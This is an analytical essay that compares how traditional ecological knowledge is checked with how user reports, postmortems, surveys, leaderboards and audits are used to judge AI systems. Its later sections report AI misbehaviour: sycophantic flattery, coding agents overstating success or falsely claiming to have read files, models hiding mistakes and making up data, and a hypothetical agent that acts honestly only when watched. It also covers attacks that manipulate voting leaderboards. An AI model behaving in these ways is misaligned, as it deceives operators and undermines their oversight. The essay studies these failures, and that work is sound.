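The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy makes a different argument, about power more than accuracy. When a government agency "integrates" traditional knowledge, it usually takes the parts that fit its existing procedures and leaves the rest. Suppose hunters tell an agency where caribou cross a river, how many to kill there, and why they owe the animals respect. The agency can map the crossing, but it will probably set the quota by its own methods and ignore the reasons for respect. The hunters have given the agency useful information without gaining any say in its decisions, and they may have less control over the hunt than before.

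Whether a claim is true and who should act on it are separate questions, and much of the dispute over testing comes from treating them as one. Nadasdy's argument does not imply that the map is wrong, and even a fair test of where the caribou cross would not answer it, because the hunters could pass every test and still have no influence over the quota. A community could also have full control of a hunt and set the quota too high because it was mistaken about the herd.

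### Letting each system check its own claims

Tengö and colleagues propose a compromise called the multiple evidence base. Indigenous, local and scientific knowledge each contribute evidence about a shared problem, and people judge each kind mainly by the standards of the system that produced it. For example, elders might question one another about a hunter's account, while scientists review the design of a survey. Everyone involved then compares the results, including any contradictions, and decides together what to investigate next.

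Tengö and colleagues contrast this with two other approaches, integration and co-production. In integration, one system adopts parts of another after checking them by its own methods, as when scientists test a traditional remedy in a laboratory. In co-production, the participants work together from the start, including on how to check the results. Tengö and colleagues think any of the three may suit a particular case, as long as the people involved choose it together.

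Traditional knowledge and scientific studies often cover different times and places. In northern Sweden, reindeer herders knew how whole landscapes had changed over long periods and how their animals used the land. Scientific studies of grazing there were more detailed but covered small areas for a short time. Neither could have replaced the other, and a three-year survey would have been a poor test of what the herders said about the previous fifty years.

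Tengö and colleagues recommend keeping traditional knowledge and survey results separate at first, mainly for fairness, but this also has a statistical advantage. If hunters adjust their accounts to match a survey, or scientists discard survey results that hunters find implausible, later agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

The weakness of the approach is that a group cannot find errors its members share. Several acknowledged experts among the fishers of St. Georges Bay independently made the same claim about hake, which is as much confirmation as an interviewer could ask for. The claim was valid by the fishers' own standards, but it was wrong. The multiple evidence base deals with such cases only if participants try to resolve contradictions rather than simply record both views.

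Molnár and Babai, in *Inviting ecologists to delve deeper into traditional knowledge*, argue that researchers should not use science to validate traditional knowledge, or the reverse, because different interpretations of nature may be equally valid. This is plausible for a belief about what people owe to animals, but harder to accept for a claim about what is in a fish's stomach, because hake either eat many young lobsters or they don't. Molnár and Babai still leave room for checking. They recommend discussing conflicting evidence with knowledge holders, and say that scientists and knowledge holders should decide together whether a traditional practice would serve a new purpose.

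Researchers can also use traditional knowledge to test scientific theories. In Vietnam, they used the knowledge of 400 fishers to test Ruddle's theory about how the monsoon winds determine when fish are available for making fermented products such as fish sauce. The fishers' accounts supported the basic idea but also revealed exceptions.

### Testing the fishing poisons

Malanbarra Yidinji elders in Queensland asked scientists to test their fishing poisons on tilapia. Rotenone, the usual poison for controlling tilapia, is controversial because it also harms other species. The elders already had a part in managing the rainforest around the Mulgrave River, but they felt that government agencies made the decisions and ignored what they knew.

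The community appointed two elders who were experts on the poisons to work with the scientists, and the elders consulted other members throughout. The team agreed to keep the plants' identities secret because the knowledge belonged to the community. Gratani and colleagues therefore call them only W and R, for the white and red colours of their sap, and they did not analyse the plants' chemistry. The secrecy protected the elders' knowledge, but other scientists cannot repeat the experiment without the community's help.

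The elders collected the plants, and the team crushed sections of stem into a paste and mixed it with water at two strengths that people typically use in the river. For each combination of plant and strength, the team placed 12 tilapia in a tank, timed how long each took to react, and then moved them to clean water to recover. Three other fish stayed in clean water throughout each trial.

The treated fish all reacted in the ways the elders had seen in the river. At the lower strength, W took an average of 625 seconds to work and R took 263. At the higher strength, the averages fell to 345 and 180 seconds. Stress from handling is unlikely to explain these results, because the untreated fish were handled too and did not react. The exact differences between the strengths are less certain, because each combination had only one batch of 12 fish, and anything unusual about a batch would have affected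 its average.

The tank test also used a different species of tilapia from the one established in the Mulgrave, the elders' own river. The plants probably affect both species, but someone would have to check before using them on a large scale.

After the experiments, the lead researcher asked the Indigenous members of the team whether they had found the testing disrespectful, and they said they had not. One said that without the experiment, government agencies "wouldn't believe you for starters". Another had been confident of the result all along, because people where he came from used a similar plant. He saw the experiment as a way to convince scientists of something he already knew. When the researcher asked what they would do with another plant, they said they would take people to see it, talk to them about it and then show them an experiment.

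They did criticise the way scientists usually work. One complained that researchers often talk to whichever local people they happen to meet, including younger people who know only what they have heard, instead of going to the elders. Another said that the team had been a little tense at first, and that trust had grown over a year and a half of working together.

Tengö and colleagues class this study as integration, the approach that critics most often accuse of being one-sided, but they accept that the study was respectful and empowering. Gratani and colleagues acknowledge that the elders' reaction may not be typical, because the elders had asked for the test. People might feel very differently if scientists challenged them to prove their claims. Also, the team's only Indigenous members were the two elders and a cultural adviser, and the person who interviewed them had become a friend.

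Gratani and colleagues used their experience to design a procedure for future cases. A team of elders, scientists and managers would consider experiments, published research, historical observations, similar knowledge from other Indigenous peoples, and folklore. The team would make sure everyone understood the evidence, relate it to what each side already knew, and then judge its value by standards they had agreed on.

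The procedure's least convincing feature is that it gives all five kinds of evidence equal weight. Evidence should count for more when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. The stunned tilapia would have been very surprising if the plants were harmless. But a story can survive for centuries without being true, like the belief on Hainan that gibbons die if they touch the ground.

Because the poisons worked, the study cannot show how the elders would have felt about a test that went against them. A test did go against the fishers of St. Georges Bay. When the researchers presented the results, many fishers were surprised and interested, and none disputed that they might have mistaken shrimp for lobster. They had less to lose than a people whose land or hunting rights depend on being believed. But fishers had also chosen where and when to look, so they had little reason to complain this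 time that the scientists had gone to the wrong place.

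## Reports from users, testers and outside reviewers of AI systems

The fishers of St. Georges Bay handled hake for a living and were still wrong about what hake eat. Regular users of an AI system may likewise see much more of it than any evaluator does without understanding what they see. A field report is a user's or operator's account of how an AI system behaved in real use. AI companies investigated several waves of these reports in 2025 and 2026. Some reports led them to discover serious faults, but for others, no one could find a single large cause.

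### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release began on Thursday the 24th and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

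Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later described as the wrong call.

The testers had noticed a change without identifying it. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly reported it during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. They were like a hunter who can see that there are fewer birds on a cliff but not where the birds have gone. Their unease was a good reason to investigate further, though OpenAI would have had to build a test for sycophancy because its release process had none.

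The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, and more ratings of the same kind would not have made it stronger. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests also counted these ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, the same bias affects both the training and the test. Someone who rates a single answer also can't see that the model would have agreed just as warmly with the opposite opinion.

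How much weight a company should give to testers' unease depends partly on how often they dislike updates that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI doesn't report in its account. If, for example, one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, then out of 100 updates they would object to eight bad ones and 18 good ones. Their objections would be right 31% of the time, which is enough to justify a week of extra tests but probably not to cancel a release. OpenAI's testers had also had few chances to learn from their mistakes, since the company had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year.

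OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such impressions, even when the measurements look good. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try an update first.

### Three faults in Claude

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining about worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By late August they had become so frequent and persistent that the company investigated and found three separate faults.

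From 5 August, a fault in Anthropic's system sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8% of them, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they divided requests among servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. A third fault, in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip), sometimes made a model drop the most probable next word. Whether this fault appeared depended on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

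Users contradicted one another, and many of them were probably right about their own experience. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The system tended to keep a user on the same server once a conversation had started. Suppose that 0.8% of requests go wrong and that each user makes 50 a day. If the bad requests are scattered at random, a third of users will meet at least one that day, and most will think nothing of it. If each user stays on one server all day, only 0.8% of users will have any trouble, but every answer they get will be affected. Those users would complain bitterly while almost everyone else saw nothing wrong.

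Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. But once the engineers knew about the compiler fault, they noticed that users' complaints about an older model, Opus 3, matched it, and they removed the faulty code from that model on 12 September. An entry from the same day in Anthropic's public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists Opus 3 as affected, so this part of the account does not depend on the company's later recollection.

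Anthropic also said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders have less reason to rely on this denial than on the list of faults. A company gains little by inventing embarrassing mistakes, but it would deny cutting quality on purpose whether or not it had done so.

### Complaints about coding agents in 2026

Much the same thing happened to Anthropic the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

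- On 4 March, the company reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. Tests had shown slightly worse results in exchange for much faster ones. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.
- On 26 March, engineers tried to save money and time by deleting old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it was doing things. They fixed the bug on 10 April.
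- On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short. It removed the instruction four days later, after one of a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use of Claude Code or through its tests. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version as the public. The fishers in Nova Scotia had made a similar objection to the biologists' samples of hake.

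The 3% drop was too small for most individuals to detect. If a model succeeds at 70% of tasks, its results on two separate sets of 500 tasks will typically differ by about three percentage points by chance. Someone who gives it 20 tasks a week cannot detect a change that small. A user who was sure after 16 April that the model had just become worse may have been doing tasks where the effect was much larger, or may have been right by luck.

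One user had much better records. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file) from 6,852 sessions. A log like this also records the times when nothing went wrong, which most complaints leave out. Laurenzo published the results on 2 April and blamed updates from February. The earliest change in Anthropic's account came on 4 March, so either something else went wrong in February or the decline began later than Laurenzo thought. If the sessions all came from one team's projects, they would also share anything unusual about that team's work.

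Anthropic's explanation did not satisfy some users, who said they felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses and had cancelled their subscriptions (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI dealt with a shorter episode in May. aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that on 15 May the head of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, acknowledged complaints about GPT-5.5. The next day he announced that his team had fixed two issues that "could explain" them. To show that the issues did explain the complaints, OpenAI would have to check whether the people who complained were the ones affected.

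### False alarms

Users also complained about Codex in autumn 2025, but that time OpenAI found no large fault. The complaints increased around 15 September, when the company released a new model for Codex. OpenAI's own use of the program and its main statistics gave no immediate sign of a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the company then moved all its employees to the same set-up as its customers, removed more than 60 optional settings that might have been causing trouble, and improved its tool for reporting problems. A small group of engineers then spent a week solely on thinking up possible causes and testing them one by one.

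They found several minor problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also using Codex differently. When a conversation becomes too long, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions included such summaries, and tests confirmed that results became worse with each one. People had also connected Codex to more outside tools. A user could therefore have correctly noticed worse results but wrongly concluded that the model had changed.

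*Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes a fault that the investigation missed, in how Codex ran other programs, such as Python. OpenAI introduced the fault on 1 October, in version 0.43, and it was still there when the company published its findings on 31 October. OpenAI's engineers had compared every version from 0.40 onwards and found no loss of performance, so their tests must have been insensitive to this fault. The user johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026, with measurements and a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. The fault cannot explain the complaints made in September, and finding it did not show how many of the later ones it had caused.

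Researchers can raise a false alarm as well. In July 2023, when many users thought that GPT-4 was getting worse, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. This seemed to confirm the users' impression, but Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version almost none. Neither version could do the task, and only the usual guess had changed.

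Sometimes users' expectations change rather than the model. Someone impressed by a model in its first week may give it harder work by the third month and see more failures. Newer models also raise the standard. A shifting baseline hides a real decline from fishers, but it can make an unchanged model seem worse to AI users.

Chance alone will also produce many sincere complaints. Suppose that an agent fails at 20% of tasks and that each user gives it 20 tasks a week. A typical user sees four failures a week, but about 3% of users will see eight or more. Among 100,000 users, that is about 3,200 people who see at least twice the usual number of failures by chance. Some of them will compare experiences online and conclude that the company has changed the model.

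### How often complaints prove right

Complaints about AI systems are easy to find in any period, but nobody seems to have measured how common they are. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026) collected complaints from one week in late August 2026 about Perplexity, DeepSeek, Gemini, Codex and Claude. Some concerned tighter usage limits or the loss of a favourite model, which are fairly easy to confirm. Checking others, such as the complaint that Perplexity's answers had become lazy, would require comparing new answers with old ones to the same questions. The collection includes no randomly chosen week for comparison and no count of satisfied users.

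In all four investigations into reports of worse answers, two by Anthropic and two by OpenAI, the company found something wrong. This does not mean that complaints are nearly always right, because a company is most likely to investigate when complaints are unusually numerous and to publish when it has something to report. Engineers who search a large system for a week will also almost always find a few bugs, whether or not those bugs caused the complaints. In October 2025, OpenAI did not think the bugs it had found amounted to a large problem.

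A fair estimate would require a company to record each wave of complaints as it arrived, before anyone knew the cause, and to publish every outcome. The company could also give some volunteers a slightly worse model, without telling any of them which version they had, and see whether that group complained more than the others.

### Voting on answers

Another way to use people's experience is to let them vote. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one before the site reveals the models' names. The site converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by *d* points should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

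Hiding the names stops people from voting for a company they like. But a visitor who doesn't know the right answer can only vote for the one that seems better, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that flattery may help an answer win votes.

Companies can also take advantage of how the site works. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each one's score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. A company could use this data to train models to win votes there.

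LMArena replied that every developer was welcome to submit more versions, and that it was not unfair to the others if one company did. This reasonably answers the charge of favouritism, but not the problem of the inflated score. Collecting new votes for the winning version would correct for luck, but it would not help if the company then released a different version. The Llama 4 model that reached second place was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released came 32nd.

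Outsiders can also manipulate leaderboards that rank models by users' votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, even though the site hid the models' names. In a simulation, the attacker needed only about a thousand votes to change a model's rank. The researchers worked with the site's developers on defences.

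### Claims that outlive a model

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in general use for only a few days, and users can no longer run it, so claims about it now depend on records made at the time. The name "GPT-4o" also covers the version before it and several others. A claim that GPT-4o encouraged people to act on impulse may therefore be true of one week in April 2025 but not of most of the model's history.

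The claim about prime numbers shows how a precise figure can mislead when people repeat it without describing the test that produced it. "From 97.6% to 2.4%" is easy to remember, but it sounds like a collapse in mathematical ability if readers don't know that all the numbers were prime.

Unlike an elder's account, a saved conversation can be copied without altering the words. But it usually omits the company's hidden instructions to the model, the hardware the model ran on, and how many ordinary conversations the user had before this one. Models also generate text partly at random, so the same version might have answered differently a minute later. Some models are easier to check because their developers publish the parameters, and anyone who keeps a copy can run the old version again.

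### Where reports go

The usefulness of a report depends heavily on where someone makes it. The main channels differ in what they usually record.

| Channel | What it usually records | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public complaint | What a user noticed | Exact version, full conversation, uses without trouble |
| Company feedback tool | The conversation, and sometimes the version and hardware | Problems that nobody noticed or reported |
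| Public vote | Which of two answers someone preferred | Whether either was correct, and how the model does in long use |
| AI Incident Database | The harm, the date and the organisations involved | Often the exact version and setting; the number of uses |
| Report under California law | The date and a short description of a very serious incident | Lesser harms and the number of uses |

A casual complaint can leave out a lot, as the thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded* on OpenAI's community forum shows. Support staff asked for the problem to be reproduced in a new chat and for that session's ID. One person who later returned to the thread could not tell whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

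The feedback tool that OpenAI improved in October 2025 collects much more. Tibo says engineers could trace a reported conversation through the whole system to the machine that produced it, and were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. The company also knows the total number of sessions, so it can calculate the rate of reports. Outsiders see neither the reports nor the total.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and it relies largely on news stories. It is useful for learning what kinds of things have gone wrong. But if the number of recorded incidents doubles from one year to the next, systems may have become more dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have taken more interest.

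Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI companies should borrow more from computer security, where outsiders routinely report weaknesses and companies sometimes pay for them. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a way to pass reports on to everyone affected, since a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others. A form with fields for the system version and the steps needed to reproduce a flaw lets another person check the claim without trusting whoever made it. But reproducing a flaw does not show how often ordinary users would meet it.

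The law requires reports only of events much more serious than a week of flattery or a month of worse code. In California, developers of the most advanced models have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. These include losing control of a model when that results in injury or death. Developers normally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The public can also submit reports but can read only the anonymous summaries that the state will publish. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious damage to people's health.

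### Outside reviewers

Most of these reports go to the company that made the model, which then decides what to tell everyone else. An outside reviewer can examine evidence that the company will not publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic did this, but because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is competent and free to disagree, though it could still have missed evidence it was not shown.

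More companies will soon have outside reviewers. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with the White House that included independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The agreement set no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced that by 31 December each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

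The companies also agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would introduce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". They are to have minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing.

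Much will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor can confirm that a company has written standards and follows them without confirming that the standards work. Anthropic's deletion bug reached the public after passing automated tests and several reviews by people and by programs, and an auditor could have certified that every one of those checks had taken place.

The companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors, who may hope to be hired again. Hiring a second auditor would help less if both relied on documents the company had selected, because both could be misled in the same way. An auditor would be more useful with direct access to complaints, the model versions they concern and the total number of uses, which users and most outside researchers cannot get. None of the deadlines announced in December concerns access to those records or publication of the auditors' findings.

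## Whether the method carries over to AI

An auditor who could see every complaint about a model would still have to decide which of them to believe. Communities of hunters and fishers have long had to make that kind of decision. The argument for using similar checks on AI has four premises:

1. People have to decide about some AI claims before any test can settle them.
2. People who have used a system for a long time know something relevant to those claims.
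3. Checking their reports against one another separates good reports from bad ones.
4. The conditions that make such checks work for knowledge of animals, ice and land also hold for AI, or people could create them.

The evidence becomes weaker further down the list.

### Deciding before a test exists

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of AI researchers. The model did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests were no longer informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). By September the company had stopped running many of its older tests of research skill. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic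 named its staff's daily use of the model as the "most significant factor" in its judgment. Staff had used the model extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing them.

A sceptic could answer that these tests were merely out of date, and that someone could write harder ones. Anthropic has written one, CoBench, in which a model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. Kinniment and colleagues have also built harder tasks. A company that can rely on its employees' opinions has less reason to pay for developing such tests.

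This is a good argument for building more tests, but companies often have to decide about a release before the next test is ready. They could postpone the release, which may be the only responsible choice if nobody can check a claim that the model will not cause a catastrophe. Still, someone has to decide how long to wait and what to do about models that people already use. Testimony can help with those decisions until a better test exists.

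### What users notice and remember

Users sometimes know about problems that researchers have hardly studied. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent did a task in a way its user had not wanted. They found 4,367 such posts and sorted the failures into 23 kinds, one of which was an agent that keeps running without making progress. They later asked 17 experienced users about this failure, and 11 had encountered it. But the researchers found only three papers on preventing it, and none concerned agents working on a user's behalf.

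However, people's unprompted memories were a poor guide to what they had experienced. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a failure before showing them any examples. Only 36 described a specific case, and together they covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about an example said they had experienced it. Across the 23 kinds, the number of people who recalled a failure unprompted had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the share who recognised it from a description. The number of Reddit reports also had almost no correlation with that share (0.03), so Reddit was useful for finding kinds of failure but not for estimating how common they are.

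Participants also expected the most serious failures, such as an agent bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). This may partly reflect inexperience, because people who had never experienced a failure tended to rate it as both more serious and harder to notice than people who had. But many users will have no reason to check whether an agent has disabled a security control if the program still works.

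Even expert users can misjudge effects that they cannot observe directly. Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR suspects that this estimate was too high. An engineer can see that an agent ignored an instruction, but has to imagine how long the work would have taken without the agent.

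Users' testimony is therefore most useful when it concerns particular events. Describing specific kinds of failure, as Mittal and colleagues did, can help people remember, but it can also suggest false memories, so the interviewer should ask for the date and, if possible, the saved session. It would also help to ask about a failure the agent could not have committed, just as the researchers in the Amazon asked villagers about an animal that did not live there.

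### Agreement among witnesses, and records

Anthropic's survey of its staff shows how easily a poor interview can produce agreement. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it, and their agreement could have wrongly reassured a reader.

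The wording also suggested the expected answer. One heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people first answered higher than "Unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never said so directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

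METR's review recommends neutral wording, more respondents, more finely graded answer options, and a description of how each person had used the model and for how long. The caribou researchers on Baffin Island took similar precautions with hunters. Anthropic could also have followed up with some of the people who answered "Unlikely", since they were just as likely to have misunderstood the question.

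A better survey would remove some bad reports, but the most convincing checks on AI behaviour have compared reports with records. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports, in which agents told programmers what they had done, with logs of the agents' actions. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 such claims, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. For example, one agent said it had ensured that a database's tables would exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its code had discarded every instruction for creating the tables.

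More readers would not have helped if all of them had relied on what the agent told them, because any false claim would have misled them all. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

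AI judges are not a safe substitute for checking the log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that an agent has finished its task, but agents that have failed often write such messages too. Adding judges can also make a verdict less accurate. On one set of questions, Kohli's panel of nine models was right 77.7% of the time, while its best member alone was right 84.2%.

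A finding is more persuasive when different kinds of evidence support it. METR found Mythos 5.1 below expert level on an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual reasoning, both of which require judgment. An Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed had a similar impression. The tests and the interview could both be misleading, but probably not for the same reason.

### Whether AI witnesses are in the same position

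Some of what AI witnesses would need is beginning to appear. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). These were the company's first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes studying what happens when people use AI in everyday work, on a large enough scale to build knowledge that a community maintains and updates. AI users can also save exact records of what happened.

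The biggest difference is that developers replace AI models within months, sometimes before users have compared their experiences. The common problems change too. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues studied, the share of failures that involved agents departing from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026.

Judgments about the overall pace of AI research can go out of date just as quickly. In September, Anthropic saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, but warned that its indicators would be slow to show a recent change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early November METR estimated the pace had roughly doubled, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Both judgments may have been reasonable at the time.

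Some of what people learn from one AI model still applies to the next. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested used models from seven companies, and every model was misleading about at least 59% of its incomplete reviews. Someone who had learned from an older agent to distrust the claim "I have read every file" would have been right to distrust it from these agents too. Experience with older models is probably a better guide to which mistakes to look for in a new model than to how often it will make them.

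A model that behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching is hard for evaluators to judge. Ordinary users have an advantage because they see the model in real use, but each user sees only how it treats them. If an agent were honest with operators who always check its logs and careless with the rest, the careful operators would sincerely vouch for it, and the others would see nothing wrong because they had not looked.

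AI could also cause a disaster of a kind that nobody has seen before. The Cree learned from the disappearance of the caribou because they survived it and the caribou eventually came back. People may not get a second chance after the worst failures of AI. The experience of thousands of users who have had no trouble is weak evidence about an event that requires conditions none of them has met. Smaller incidents may show how a disaster could begin, but only if they would share its cause.

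Witnesses to AI behavior are also not fully independent of one another, so counting them overstates the evidence. The 16 people in Anthropic's survey worked for one company, and many of them probably used the same tools and discussed the model with one another. Outside a company, users read the same forums and news. After a newspaper reports that an agent hid a failure, readers may mistake an ordinary bug for another case. An investigator should ask when each person first noticed the problem, and give more weight to logs from before the story appeared.

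AI can also write the reports. If a programmer asks an agent to draft an account of what went wrong, the report may be the agent's version of events under the programmer's name. Ten programmers could submit ten reports that all repeat one model's mistake. The Baffin Island rule would help here too. Witnesses should say what they saw for themselves and what the agent told them, and attach the original log.

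Investigators could create better conditions than these. They could recruit operators from unrelated organisations, keep one version of a model available for a year, and record each operator's observations before the operators talked to one another. This would take money and the developer's cooperation, and the developer may limit what anyone else learns. Anthropic's agreement with METR gave the company a general right to veto publication of the review of its February report, though Anthropic did not use that right. Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's later assessment, which it said was meant to protect information that could help other AI developers.

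Even so, after a year of observation, most people would probably have stopped using the model being observed. The last premise therefore holds best for behavior that persists from one model to the next, and hardly holds at all for the details of a new model.

### Borrowing without consent

Some Indigenous people object to outsiders using their ideas to govern AI. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* describes a 2026 study that based proposals for AI governance on the Māori concept of *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) and the Navajo concept of *hózhó* (balance and harmony). Karaitiana Taiuru, an expert on Indigenous control of data, said that non-Indigenous engineers writing such frameworks was a form of digital colonialism. He also objected that treating the two concepts as equivalent units removes what is specific to each. Nicole Horseherder,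 a Navajo environmental activist, said that Indigenous knowledge is not data to be harvested. The researchers accept that their proposals remain theoretical until the communities themselves have validated, criticised or refined them.

This objection applies to only some of what AI evaluators might learn from research on traditional knowledge. Courts also question witnesses separately and ask how they know something, and no people owns these ideas. But a company would need permission to use a particular people's procedure, and reading about Inuit hunters would not justify advertising its audit as Indigenous. Taiuru's complaint about lost detail also applies to the idea of a single "Indigenous method". An Inuit elder who refuses to repeat hearsay and an Aboriginal cousin who checks the telling of a story belong to different societies and have different reasons for what they do.

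A borrowed check can also work less well outside its original context. Pauloosie Angmalik was careful about what he repeated because his neighbours would remember if he got it wrong, but an anonymous user who posts a false complaint about an AI model risks almost nothing. In parts of Australia, the relatives who check a story have a duty to keep it accurate, whereas an employee told to check a colleague's report still answers to the same manager as that colleague. Anyone who wants to adapt such a practice should ask the people who use it what makes it work, and let them refuse. The Queensland team that tested fishing poisons worked with elders in this way.

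### An agent that does not hide its failures

Suppose a company claims that its new agent does not hide failed work from its operators. The agent is deployed at 3,000 organisations, and after a month none has reported a case. If every case would have led to a report, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the share of organisations where the agent hid a failure.

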